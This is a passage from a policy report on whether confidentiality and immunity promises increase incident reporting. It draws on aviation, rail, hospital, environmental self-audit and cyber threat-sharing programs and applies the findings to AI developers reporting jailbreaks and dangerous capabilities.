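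A compromise took effect on July 1, 1979. The waiver now protects only the person who files the report, and that person must prove they filed it within ten days. The violation must be inadvertent, and the reporter must have a clean record, which NASA now defines as no violations in the previous five years. The FAA may still investigate and record a violation, but it cannot fine or suspend a reporter who meets these conditions. In 1979 the FAA also made the limit on using reports firmer by writing it into its regulations.

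Reporting probably did not slow after the change. NASA received 1,357 reports in the third quarter of 1977, or about 450 a month, and the total had passed 17,000 by June 1979, which implies a similar monthly rate. Cheaney and Billings, in *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, put the total above 25,000 in 1980, so about 8,000 reports had arrived in roughly a year after the change.

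That doesn't prove narrower immunity was harmless. NASA's *And Now We Are 20* (1999) says the ASRS newsletter also began in July 1979, because a survey had found that many pilots did not know about the system or its immunity. One report had previously protected everyone on a flight deck, but the new rule gave each person a reason to file separately, so NASA may have received more reports about fewer incidents.

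Reynard concluded that a reporting system could conceivably succeed without waiving penalties, but not without a use limit. The 1979 figures are consistent with this, but ASRS has never operated without a waiver. The pilots' association AOPA writes in *NASA ASRS Reports* that pilots often file to obtain the waiver, so some would presumably not report without it.

### Air traffic controllers

Controllers filed 34 percent of the early ASRS reports and about 44 percent of the first 14,000. In May 1999 they filed only 48 of 2,677, or less than 2 percent. The original waiver had covered controllers, but the 1979 version left them to the internal rules of the FAA, their employer. The loss of immunity could explain part of the decline, but so could the events of 1981, when the FAA fired more than 11,000 striking controllers and the union that had supported ASRS lost its right to represent them.

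Reporting by controllers later rose, after the FAA and a new controllers' union set up a separate nonpunitive program, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which passes reports to NASA. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* counts 25,293 controller reports from 2001 through 2011. Of these, 17,216 came through ATSAP from late 2009 onward, or nearly 700 a month. Reports sent directly to NASA averaged about 60 a month over the whole period. Controllers' share of the reports NASA received rose from about 1 percent to about 10 percent, according to the foundation.

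Controllers could already report to NASA, so an independent host was evidently not enough for them. ATSAP protected them from discipline by their employer and had their union's backing. It was also new and well publicized, so it is unclear how much the protection contributed to the increase in reports.

Reporting rose even more sharply in Denmark. Controllers who reported a mistake used to risk punishment, and journalists could request the reports under freedom of information law. A law passed in 2001 made reporting compulsory, exempted reports from disclosure and made it an offense to breach their confidentiality. It also protected anyone who reported within 72 hours, except after accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. According to Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the new system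 and more than 900 in its first year.

An increase this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But Denmark introduced a duty to report, immunity and secrecy at the same time, and it also asked controllers to report many kinds of event that they had not reported before. The comparison shows that such a package can work, but it does not show which part caused the increase.

| Change | Secrecy | Immunity | Recipient | Reports |
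|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA near-miss system, after about a year | No known change | Withdrawn | FAA | Fell sharply |
| Move to ASRS, 1976 | Stronger | About the same | NASA instead of the FAA | Up about tenfold |
| ASRS compromise, 1979 | Firmer use limit | Narrower | NASA | No visible fall |
| US controllers, from 2009 | Similar | Stronger | FAA and union program, then NASA | Up roughly tenfold |
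| Danish controllers, 2001 | Stronger | Stronger | No independent host | From about 15 a year to over 900 |

An independent host seems to help most where reporters distrust the regulator. Denmark's system worked without one, perhaps because a statute made the promise to reporters believable and controllers had to report anyway. Immunity mattered in the near-miss system, but the FAA also broke a promise when it withdrew immunity, so some of the fall in reports may reflect anger or distrust. The 1979 compromise kept most of the protection an honest reporter would need, which may be why people kept reporting.

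### Railways

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) with the Federal Railroad Administration (NASA, *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, 2026). Railroad workers report mistakes that could have caused an accident, such as passing a stop signal. NASA removes their names, and a team from the union, the railroad and the government reviews each report and recommends changes. The railroad and the regulator agree not to discipline workers for events they report that the program covers.

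The system began with pilot projects in 2007. An early government evaluation of one site found that crews moved more cars between incidents after the program started, and that relations between workers and managers improved. The number of cars moved between incidents is a more useful measure than the number of reports, because it does not depend on how willing people are to report. But the program was voluntary, and a railroad that volunteers may already be improving in other ways. The evaluation also cannot separate the effect of confidentiality from the effect of the review teams, which gave workers a say in what the railroad fixed.

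### Hospitals

American hospitals are a closer parallel to AI companies, because the organization decides whether to take part. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of medical errors to an outside patient safety organization, which analyzes them and gives advice. The reports are confidential, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain them or use them in court. Patients can still sue over an injury and obtain their ordinary medical records.

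In 2019 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found that 59 percent of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Nearly all of those hospitals considered it valuable, and 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent future events. Some hospitals did not participate because they thought doing so would duplicate their other safety work. The inspector general also found uncertainty about what the legal protections covered.

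About four in ten hospitals thus turned down a strong promise of secrecy, at least some because they saw little to gain, as the sharing condition predicts. Federal rules for health insurance marketplaces also gave larger hospitals a reason to join, so participation rates don't isolate the effect of the promise. The hospitals that praised the feedback had chosen to participate, so others might find it less useful.

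Denmark again made reporting compulsory. Since 2004, hospital staff have had to report harmful errors and near misses, and neither employers nor health authorities may punish them for doing so. Local safety staff remove names before sending the reports to the national authority. The duty later spread to general practitioners, nursing homes and pharmacies, so report totals after that cover a much larger workforce.

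*To Err Is Human*, the 2000 report that began the modern patient safety movement, explains in its chapter *Error Reporting Systems* that reporting can hold providers accountable or produce lessons for others. One system can do both in principle, but this is difficult in practice. A hospital that expects punishment will describe an error cautiously, while families may reasonably object if nobody is held responsible for a death. A common compromise, which California's AI law partly follows, is to require reports only of the most serious harm.

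Some doctors think hospitals were wrong to follow aviation so closely on incident reporting. In The Health Care Blog's *Another Look* (2009), the physician Robert Wachter criticized patient safety advocates for an "unquestioning embrace" of the practice. Hospitals make far more errors than airlines have near misses, so they can quickly receive more reports than their staff can study. A promise of confidentiality that brought in thousands more would mostly add to the backlog.

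### Reading report counts

ASRS has grown enormously, which its supporters often cite as proof of success.

| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Early years | About 400 |
| 2007 | 3,800 |
| 2019 | About 9,000 |
| 2020 | About 5,500 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| 2026 | Generally more than 10,000 |

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the averages for the early period and 2023, and NASA (2008) gives the one for 2007. The 2026 figure is rounded and comes from the newsletter for the system's fiftieth anniversary. The actual count for February 2026 was 8,846.

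The growth in reports does not mean that flying became twenty times more dangerous. Online filing began in October 2007 and within a year accounted for about half of the reports sent directly to NASA. Airlines set up their own reporting programs and passed on many of the results. Flight attendants and mechanics also began to file in larger numbers. The waiver did not become more generous in a way that could explain the growth, so the growth is poor evidence for the effect of immunity.

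A fall in reports can be equally misleading. NASA (2021) attributes the 39 percent drop between 2019 and 2020 to the pandemic, which grounded aircraft. Dividing reports by the number of flights would correct for traffic, but not for changes in people's willingness to report.

Reports can rise while safety improves. Suppose an airline has 1,000 dangerous mistakes in a year and pilots report 5 percent of them, or 50. A confidentiality guarantee raises the reporting rate to 20 percent, and lessons from the reports cut the number of mistakes to 800. The airline now receives 160 reports, more than three times as many as before, although there are 20 percent fewer mistakes. If mistakes had instead risen to 1,200, it would have received 240 reports. Reports rise in both cases, so nobody could tell from the count alone whether safety had improved.

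NASA called the 2023 surge in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be true, but the count could also have risen because more aircraft were flying or more pilots wanted the waiver. *Incident reporting and patient safety* cites the view of Charles Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, that counting incidents is largely a waste of time because reports capture an unknown fraction of what happens. It adds that hospitals' monthly totals mainly measure how willing staff are to report.

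A study of confidentiality guarantees should measure willingness to report. Report counts are useful for this if the number of underlying events stays steady and the same people can report through the same channels. The Danish count, which covers a short period, comes closest to meeting these conditions, though the range of reportable events changed. Report counts don't show whether the reports make anyone safer. Reynard thought it reasonable to say that ASRS had saved lives, but accepted that nobody can document an accident that did not happen.

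### What carries over to AI companies

AI companies, like pilots, could have reason to prefer reporting to a body that cannot punish them. After the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, a developer might describe a jailbreak more frankly to a research body than to an agency that can take its products offline. The research body would need a firm limit on how reports could be used, because a regulator that could demand its files would in effect still receive the reports. NASA also needed time to build its record, which by June 1979 covered more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality.

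Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI developers. Once NASA removes the names and airline from a report of a missed altitude, any of thousands of pilots could have written it. There are too few leading AI developers to hide the source this way, so the host would have to rely on restricting who reads the report and what they may do with it.

Publishing AI threat reports is also riskier, because a detailed account of a jailbreak could teach attackers to use it, whereas pilots can read about a confusing runway sign without anyone exploiting it. ASRS can publish unverified reports because similar events recur and one false report matters little among thousands. A report that a customer is close to building a biological weapon may have no precedent, so someone would have to check it quickly, probably by contacting the company that sent it, which would be impossible if the host had destroyed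 the company's contact details.

The largest difference is who decides to report. A pilot can send NASA a form without asking the airline, and the waiver protects the pilot's license. An engineer at an AI company who finds a dangerous capability usually needs permission to disclose it, and the company's lawyers will consider lawsuits and competitors as well as penalties. The evidence from aviation would apply more directly to a channel for individual employees. Firms that report their own environmental violations are a better comparison for decisions made by the company.

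## Companies that report their own environmental violations

A factory that discovers it has broken an environmental law faces much the same choice as an AI developer that discovers a jailbreak. Both must decide whether to report a problem when doing so can bring fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. American states have adopted different protections at different times. Some laws keep a company's findings secret and others waive its penalties, so researchers can try to separate the two effects. In the most detailed comparison, sites in states that waived penalties were about twice as likely to report a violation to the federal government, while secrecy made no detectable difference. Very few sites reported anything under either kind of law.

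### Audit privilege and immunity

An environmental audit is a company's inspection of its own operations. Audit privilege keeps the report out of court and public files. Under ALEC's *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, an audit report "shall not be subject to discovery", the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's documents. Privilege usually doesn't cover information that another law requires the company to report, and a company typically loses the privilege if it doesn't correct the violation.

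Immunity reduces or waives the penalty for a violation that a company reports, but anyone with the legal power to demand the audit report can still obtain it.

Oregon passed the first of these laws in November 1993, and other states followed over the next few years. Illinois repealed its law in 2005, according to the federal list *State Audit Privilege and Immunity Laws & Self-Disclosure Laws and Policies*. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counted 22 states with full immunity, 20 of which also had audit privilege. Four more had privilege alone, and another 17 had only a milder policy of reducing penalties. Any attempt to separate the effect of privilege from that of immunity therefore relies heavily on the six or so states that had one without the other.

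### The federal Audit Policy

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator, opposes both kinds of state law. In December 1995 it issued its own safe harbor, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), usually called the Audit Policy. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) sets out the policy's nine conditions.

The company must find the violation through an audit or a similar systematic check, not through legally required monitoring. It must report the violation within 21 days and before the government announces an inspection or anyone gives notice of a lawsuit. It must correct the violation within 60 days, take steps to prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. The policy excludes repeat violations, breaches of an existing order, and violations that caused serious harm or imminent danger.

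A company that meets all nine conditions pays no punitive penalty. One that found the violation by chance but meets the other eight gets a 75 percent reduction. The EPA also does not recommend criminal prosecution of companies that act in good faith, if there was no actual harm. The policy is still in effect, and in March 2026 the law firm Bracewell (2026) was advising companies that audits could reduce their penalties under federal and state policies.

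The Audit Policy offers leniency to companies that report their own violations, but it does not promise to keep their names confidential. Stafford used a freedom of information request to obtain the names of the facilities that reported in 2001.

### What companies choose to report

In 2001, 1,158 facilities reported a violation under the policy, or about one in every thousand that the EPA regulated. Of about 631,000 hazardous waste sites, 325 reported one. Regulators inspected about 3 percent of those sites that year and found violations at roughly a third of the ones they visited. They tend to pick sites where they expect problems, so the rate at uninspected sites was probably lower. But even if it was only a tenth as high, about 20,000 of those sites would have had violations to report.

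Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the cases filed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 with violations that regulators had found. Reporting and recordkeeping failures made up more than 90 percent of the violations that companies disclosed, and the disclosures involved emissions less often than the cases regulators found.

The policy's design helps explain this. The EPA waives the punitive part of a penalty but still collects whatever the company saved by breaking the law, so a company can't profit from a violation by reporting it later. In a hypothetical example, inspectors have a 10 percent chance of catching a company that doesn't report itself.

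| | Missing form | Missing pollution equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Money the company saved | $1,000 | $500,000 |
| Punitive penalty | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Average cost of staying silent | $2,100 | $60,000 |
| Cost of reporting | $1,000 | $500,000 |

The company reports the missing form but hides the missing equipment, even though the policy covers both. Similarly, if a safe harbor for AI developers waived fines but left them open to lawsuits, they might report harmless jailbreaks but not report one that had helped someone build a weapon.

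### Secrecy and immunity measured separately

Four studies estimate the effects of audit privilege and immunity separately. Stafford examined which hazardous waste sites reported to the EPA in 2001, adjusting for site size, inspection history, region and how strictly each state enforced the law. Short and Toffel (2005), in *Turning Themselves In*, assembled a large dataset on facilities' use of the Audit Policy. Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, looked at whether S&P 500 companies audited themselves and complied with the Clean Air Act. Guerrero and Innes tracked toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states between 1989 and 2003.

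| Study | Outcome | Audit privilege | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford | Reports to the EPA | No clear effect | More reports |
| *Turning Themselves In* | Reports to the EPA | No evidence of an effect | Some evidence of more reports |
| Khanna and Widyawati | Self-audits | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Khanna and Widyawati | Clean Air Act compliance | Worse | No clear effect |
| Guerrero and Innes | Toxic emissions | Lower | Higher |

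Stafford estimates that a typical site had about a 2 in 10,000 chance of reporting a violation in 2001, and that state immunity added about another 2 in 10,000. Among the roughly 35,000 sites that produced the most hazardous waste, the estimated effect was similar but no longer statistically significant. This leaves the effect uncertain for the companies that most resemble frontier AI developers. It does not show that large companies ignore immunity, because an effect is harder to detect in a much smaller sample.

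Stafford's estimate of the effect of privilege is also imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, privilege could have had any effect from halving the chance that a company reports a violation to raising it by almost half. The study therefore rules out a large benefit from privilege, but not a modest one.

Audit privilege is also an imperfect test of a confidentiality guarantee because it protects the audit behind a report, while the promises that AI companies want would cover the report itself. Stafford suggests that privilege alone gives a company no direct reason to disclose, although it may reassure a company that fears its report would alert others to audit records they could subpoena.

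Companies also could not be sure that courts would honor the privilege. The law firm Adams and Reese describes a 2021 ruling in which a federal court in Texas refused to apply the state's audit privilege to a Clean Air Act lawsuit, relying heavily on the EPA's opposition to such laws. Companies that foresaw this would have trusted the state's promise less, which may partly explain why privilege did not increase reports. State immunity had a similar weakness, because a state cannot waive federal penalties, but reports to the EPA were still more common in states that offered it.

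### Do the laws reduce pollution?

Encouraging reports is useful only if it reduces pollution, and secrecy looks better by that measure. Guerrero and Innes estimated that audit privilege reduced toxic emissions by about 16 percent of the average in one version of their model and 8 percent in another. Full immunity raised them by about 12 percent and 5 percent, respectively. In either version, adopting both policies would lower a state's emissions by about 4 percent. *Self-Policing Statutes* (Guerrero and Innes 2013), the published version of the study, again found that privilege tended to reduce pollution.

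They explain the difference by supposing that both protections encourage companies to audit themselves and fix what they find, but that full immunity also makes companies less careful to avoid violations. An AI developer that expected to be forgiven for any jailbreak it reported might likewise spend less on testing before release.

But the study did not measure auditing. Khanna and Widyawati measured it and found no clear increase under either law. They also found that privilege was associated with worse compliance. The two studies cover different companies and outcomes, so they could both be right, but there is no direct evidence that privilege works by increasing auditing.

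Another weakness of the emissions figures is that companies report them themselves. Stretesky found in *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* that failing to file a summary of toxic releases was the most common violation of the reporting law behind most Audit Policy cases. If immunity led companies to admit this violation and file the missing summaries, recorded emissions could rise without any increase in pollution.

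States also choose their laws, which complicates every comparison here. A state that passes an immunity law may have friendlier relations between companies and regulators, which could themselves encourage reports. Stafford compares states in a single year, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the law from the effect of those relations. Guerrero and Innes compare each industry in a state with itself over time, which removes differences that last throughout the period. It does not remove the effect of other environmental policy changes that a new legislature makes when it passes a privilege law.

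Guerrero and Innes reply that the average industry was too small to influence the law, since it produced less than 0.2 percent of its state's emissions. That is not very reassuring, because industries can lobby together. The Texas Chemical Council, for example, lobbied hard for the state's 1995 law on behalf of a whole sector.

### The threat of inspection

Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them, taken action against them or singled them out for closer scrutiny. Stafford likewise found fewer reports from sites that had gone five years without an inspection, a group that included nearly 90 percent of sites. Both results fit the theory that companies report violations when they expect to be caught, as in the models of compulsory reporting. But regulators also inspect sites where they expect violations, and those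 sites may have more to report.

Stretesky reached the opposite conclusion by comparing 551 companies that had reported their own violations in fiscal 1999 or 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught. The companies that reported had been inspected more often in the previous two years, an average of 0.89 times per facility against 0.37. But they were also larger, and 58 percent of their cases involved the law on reporting toxic chemicals, compared with 8 percent of the other companies' cases. After adjusting for such differences, Stretesky found no link between inspections and reporting, and concluded that more enforcement does little to encourage companies to report their own violations.

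That conclusion goes too far, because every company in the comparison group had already been caught. If inspections scare some violators into reporting themselves and catch others, both groups grow, and the ratio between them may not change. A proper test would need data on companies that broke the law, didn't report it and weren't caught, and nobody has a list of those. Overall, the evidence modestly favors the view that inspections encourage companies to report their violations.

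Immunity may have less effect on AI developers than on the companies in the environmental data. Those companies faced at least some risk of inspection, while an AI developer that keeps a jailbreak to itself runs little risk of detection.

Telling companies what protection exists is a cheaper way to encourage disclosure. The EPA sent letters about the Audit Policy to companies in certain industries, and companies in those industries had about 3.4 times the odds of having reported violations in Stretesky's sample. The ratio fell to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant when Stretesky compared companies within the same industry. Small companies seemed to respond more than large ones, probably because large companies already employed people who kept track of such policies.

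The number of companies reporting each year also rose and fell while the basic offer stayed the same. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ), it climbed through 2002, dropped sharply in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then dropped again.

### What happens after a report

Companies that reported violations received smaller fines and were also less likely to be inspected. By Stafford's estimates, a typical hazardous waste site had a 1.87 percent chance of being inspected in 2002, but only a 0.04 percent chance if it had reported a violation the year before. For a typical site with a recent record of violations, the chance fell from about 15 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Across all sites, a report reduced the chance of inspection by four-fifths on average.

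This relief rewards companies for reporting, which a promise of secrecy does not do. It also gives them a reason to report something trivial to keep inspectors away from something serious. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that companies might use minor violations as "red herrings" in this way, and the relief is large enough to make the tactic worthwhile. Stafford did not show that companies do this.

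Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of companies that reported violations. Those that also committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, and Toffel and Short concluded that the reduced scrutiny was warranted. However, companies that already planned to improve may have been the most willing to report, so reporting may not have caused the improvement. A few companies could also have exploited the system even though performance improved on average.

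An agency could similarly reward AI developers that report often by testing their models less frequently. It would have to judge how serious the reports are, because a developer can generate minor jailbreaks almost without limit.

### The dispute over audit privilege

Companies campaigned for audit privilege on the grounds that candid self-audits had become legally risky. Regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers were obtaining audit reports, so a thorough audit could produce evidence against the company that conducted it. *State Environmental Audit Privileges* (1997) describes the hope that a promise of confidentiality would lead companies to conduct "searching self-audits", and the objection that the laws would protect secrecy.

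People who lived near a Cincinnati landfill sued its operator, Waste Management, in 1989. Their lawyer, David Altman, obtained documents indicating that the company knew gases were escaping and had not taken the required steps to stop them. After Ohio passed an audit privilege law in 1997, the company claimed that the documents came from self-audits and tried unsuccessfully to get them back. The settlement paid for residents' health examinations. Altman said that if the privilege law had been passed earlier, it would have kept the documents from the residents. He objected less to immunity, because the public at least learns what the government has forgiven.

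The evidence supports the critics on whether secrecy increases disclosure. Neither study of reports to the EPA found an increase, and Khanna and Widyawati found no clear increase in audits. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures interviewed staff at 988 manufacturing facilities by telephone and found that companies in states with privilege or immunity laws were no more likely than others to audit themselves or disclose violations. Because the survey grouped the two protections together, it is also some evidence against immunity. It is much less clear whether privilege increased pollution, because Khanna and Widyawati's results conflict with those of Guerrero and Innes.

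An equivalent privilege for AI developers would keep their internal safety tests out of court, even tests that had revealed a danger before someone was hurt. The environmental record gives little reason to expect many more reports in exchange. A guarantee that covers only the government's copy, like the one in the 2002 critical infrastructure program, would not keep those tests out of court.

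## The record of cyber threat sharing programs

Since 2015, a US law has protected companies that share much the same threat information that AI developers hold. Legal protection alone does not seem to keep companies sharing. Participation in the main federal program fell by about two-thirds between 2020 and 2024, although the law did not change. Several experts and industry groups expected sharing to collapse when the law lapsed in 2025, but nobody has published figures showing that it did.

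### How Automated Indicator Sharing works

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free exchange for cyber threat indicators that CISA has run since 2016 under the 2015 Act. Companies, ISACs, state governments, foreign partners and federal agencies can join. A participant signs the terms of use and connects its security software to CISA's system. The software can then send indicators it detects, such as a malicious address, in a standard format that other security tools read. An automated check looks for personal information and passes doubtful cases to a human reviewer. CISA then removes the sender's identity and distributes the indicator in real time, so a bank's firewall can block an address that attackers have just used against a hospital.

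CISA distributes indicators through three collections. One is for federal agencies, one is open to every participant, and a much smaller one is for nonfederal organizations that sign an additional agreement. CISA adds the three together in its totals, so an indicator that appears in two collections is counted twice.

A company that shares through AIS gets anonymity as well as the Act's immunity, disclosure exemption and use limits, and few AI developers could expect stronger protections.

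### Participants and indicators

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) must review the program every two years. Its *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the longest series of figures. The indicator totals include defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Nonfederal participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
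| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The totals may not be very accurate. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not trace the 2019 and 2020 figures to source documents. In 2018, CISA had shut down the dashboard that produced such counts because it lacked staff, and by the time of the audit it needed a contractor to query the system.

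The number of participants is a poor measure of how much they share. In 2021 the program lost half its participants, but the volume shared fell by only 18 percent, so most of those that left can't have been contributing much. Two years later it lost another third, yet the volume rose by 30 percent.

The number of indicators shared depends almost entirely on one or two large contributors. One federal agency supplied about 9 million of the 9.9 million indicators in 2021. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on indicators from its own customers. That year it supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent of those in the federal collection, or about 86 percent of the total. All other contributors supplied roughly 1.5 million.

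DHS OIG does not publish the share of indicators that comes from companies each year, but these figures set rough limits on it. Under the same law, companies supplied at most about a tenth of the indicators in 2021 and at least 86 percent in 2024.

### Why the numbers fell

The 2022 collapse in volume had little to do with companies. The federal agency that supplied most of the indicators stopped sharing because of "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system into AIS, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*, which covers the inspector general's 2024 report. The federal collection shrank from about 9.5 million indicators to 414,000, while the other two collections together fell only from about 404,000 to 396,000.

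The loss of participants is harder to explain. The inspector general mainly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep them. CISA paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation, and at least one major organization learned of AIS only through its own research. But more than three-quarters of the net loss between 2020 and 2024 came in 2021, before the pause. CISA was already short of money and staff that year, and it cut two contractor positions in August after losing their funding.

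Fear of legal liability is an unlikely cause of the decline, because federal agencies left at the same rate as everyone else. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of federal participants fell from 52 to 18 and the number of nonfederal participants fell from 252 to 87, a drop of 65 percent in each group. Agencies don't need protection from customers' lawsuits or antitrust claims, so they probably left for some other reason, which may well have driven companies away too.

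Some of the organizations that left may still use the data. Agencies can receive it indirectly through another CISA service, and companies can get it through an ISAC or a commercial security product. The fall in direct connections therefore overstates how many organizations stopped using the data. It may be a closer measure of how many stopped contributing, since an organization that only reads the data through a vendor sends nothing back.

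### What participants received in return

DHS OIG (2020) found that AIS had gained participants and indicators but had made limited progress on the quality of its information. Agencies and companies interviewed for DHS OIG's 2022 review said most of the indicators lacked the context that would help them decide what to do. A security team can't tell from an internet address alone why it is dangerous or whether attackers still use it.

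Participants received some incorrect indicators, including alerts about harmless addresses, which can lead a company to block legitimate traffic. After enough false alarms, a security team may reasonably stop acting on the feed. CISA expanded its list of known harmless items and in 2022 began giving recipients a score for how far it could corroborate an indicator.

Complaints continued after the upgrade. The Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) covers reviews by inspectors general across the government of sharing in 2023 and 2024. The Treasury's security center said that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The center chose to get CISA's indicators through a commercial aggregator instead of AIS. The Energy Department described "information-sharing fatigue" among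 industry partners who received too many poorly labeled indicators.

Government agencies do use better information when they receive it. In 2021, after attackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds' widely used network software, participants shared details of the malware, which CISA and a military cyber unit used to analyze the variants and trace their origins.

Small and unrepresentative samples weaken the case that poor quality drove participants away. The 2022 review relied on interviews with eight organizations. For the 2025 review, DHS OIG asked 135 participants for their views. Only ten responded, all of them private, and they found AIS useful. None of these reviews appears to have surveyed the organizations that had left, which were best placed to say why they did.

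### Predictions about the lapse

The 2015 Act lapsed for about six weeks from October 1, 2025, and again for a few days at the start of February 2026. If the Act's protections cause companies to share, companies should have shared less during the lapses.

Before the law first lapsed, many people predicted that threat sharing would collapse. Emily Park, a Democratic staffer on the Senate committee responsible for the law, expected "maybe an 80 to 90% reduction" in the flow of threat information, according to CyberScoop's *Here’s what could happen if CISA 2015 expires next month*. Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, expected most private sharing to shut down. A former Defense Department adviser, quoted in a client note from the law firm Baker McKenzie, thought sharing would almost stop overnight.

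Park's figure was a guess, qualified with "maybe" and "potentially". But CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, repeated it in March 2026, after both lapses, to argue that sharing would decline sharply if the law expired permanently. Not everyone expected a disaster, and CyberScoop pointed out that some of the organizations that gave these warnings benefit from the law.

Shuart also described how the damage would happen. Under the Act, a company's security chief can decide to share, but without it the decision would move to the general counsel, who would see antitrust and other legal risks and have little reason to take them.

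### What happened during the lapses

About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, who runs CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady right now" but gave no figures (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025)). His statement is more credible because the administration wanted Congress to renew the law for ten years, and a collapse in sharing would have helped its case. But Andersen credited the steadiness to CISA's reputation, so the statement also made his agency look good.

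Other accounts describe some slowing. CNAS (2026) concluded in May that sharing "did not collapse, but uncertainty slowed it". The chief security officer of Health-ISAC, which serves hospitals and other health organizations, had noticed that companies were less willing to share critical information with the federal government. A senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said that members were involving lawyers more before sharing threat intelligence. Shuart had predicted this mechanism, though its effect was apparently much smaller than predicted.

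FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, reported that some companies said they would keep sharing, while others demurred. By October 2026, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance had seen little change among organizations that already shared.

No agency, ISAC or company appears to have published the number of indicators or contributors before, during and after either lapse. CISA could presumably produce these figures for AIS, since it counts indicators by year. The available accounts are still enough to rule out with some confidence an across-the-board fall of 80 to 90 percent, because people who work with the information every day would have noticed.

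AIS volume would be a poor measure in any case, because one platform supplied 86 percent of it in 2024. On that pattern, if every other participant had stopped sharing during the lapse, volume would have fallen by only 14 percent. If that platform alone had stopped on its lawyers' advice, volume would have fallen by 86 percent, and Park's prediction would have seemed exactly right because of one company's decision. The number of active contributors would be a better test.

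### Other changes at the same time

The first lapse of CISA 2015 began when the government shut down and ended when it reopened on November 12, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?* Any change in sharing over those six weeks could therefore have come from the loss of the law's protection or from the shortage of officials to share with.

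The Trump administration had also cut CISA's funding by the time the law expired, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had sent fewer alerts over the following year, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars". Health-ISAC's security chief likewise noticed less information coming from the FBI, Homeland Security and CISA. The law protects companies that share, so its lapse doesn't directly explain why the government sent out less. But the Swiss survey found that companies share more when they expect something useful back, so fewer alerts from CISA could reduce their sharing even if the law were permanent.

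Federal agencies could serve as a comparison group. They went through the same shutdown and dealt with the same depleted CISA, but they did not lose protection from lawsuits. If the number of companies contributing to AIS fell much further in October 2025 than the number of agencies did, the lapse in that protection would be the most likely reason. Shutdowns disrupt agencies more than companies, which would tend to hide the effect of the lapse, so a much larger drop among companies would be fairly convincing evidence.

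The second lapse provides less evidence. It lasted only about two working days, from a Friday night until the president signed the extension the following Tuesday. Companies with an automated feed may not have had time to decide whether to switch it off.

Such short lapses are a weak test of what would happen if the Act expired permanently, and many companies also had contracts and sector arrangements that did not depend on it. Daniel's suspicion that the uncertainty put off organizations that had not yet started sharing is plausible, because a newcomer has to convince its lawyers that joining is worth the expense, and they can see when the Act will next expire. This effect would also be the hardest to detect, because a company that never joins does not cause a drop in the figures.

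### Meetings between companies and government

Companies lost another protection in March 2025, when Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The council gave groups of companies a legally protected setting in which to talk with the federal government. Whereas the 2015 Act protects indicators, CIPAC protected conversations that might cover a company's weak points or its plans for responding to a future attack.

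The council's planned replacement is called ANCHOR. As of February 2026, companies had no confirmation that it would offer the same protection, and FDD warned that this doubt could weaken the trust ANCHOR was meant to rebuild. The warning is reasonable but still a prediction. Nobody seems to have published how many meetings companies held with officials before and after the council closed, or what they stopped discussing.

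CIPAC helped AIS in 2019 and 2020, when its working group on threat sharing brought companies and state and local officials into discussions with CISA. AIS participation peaked in those years, and CISA credited its outreach at the time, including such discussions, for the growth in sharing. CIPAC closed long after participation had fallen, so its closure can't explain the decline.

### What is known about ISACs

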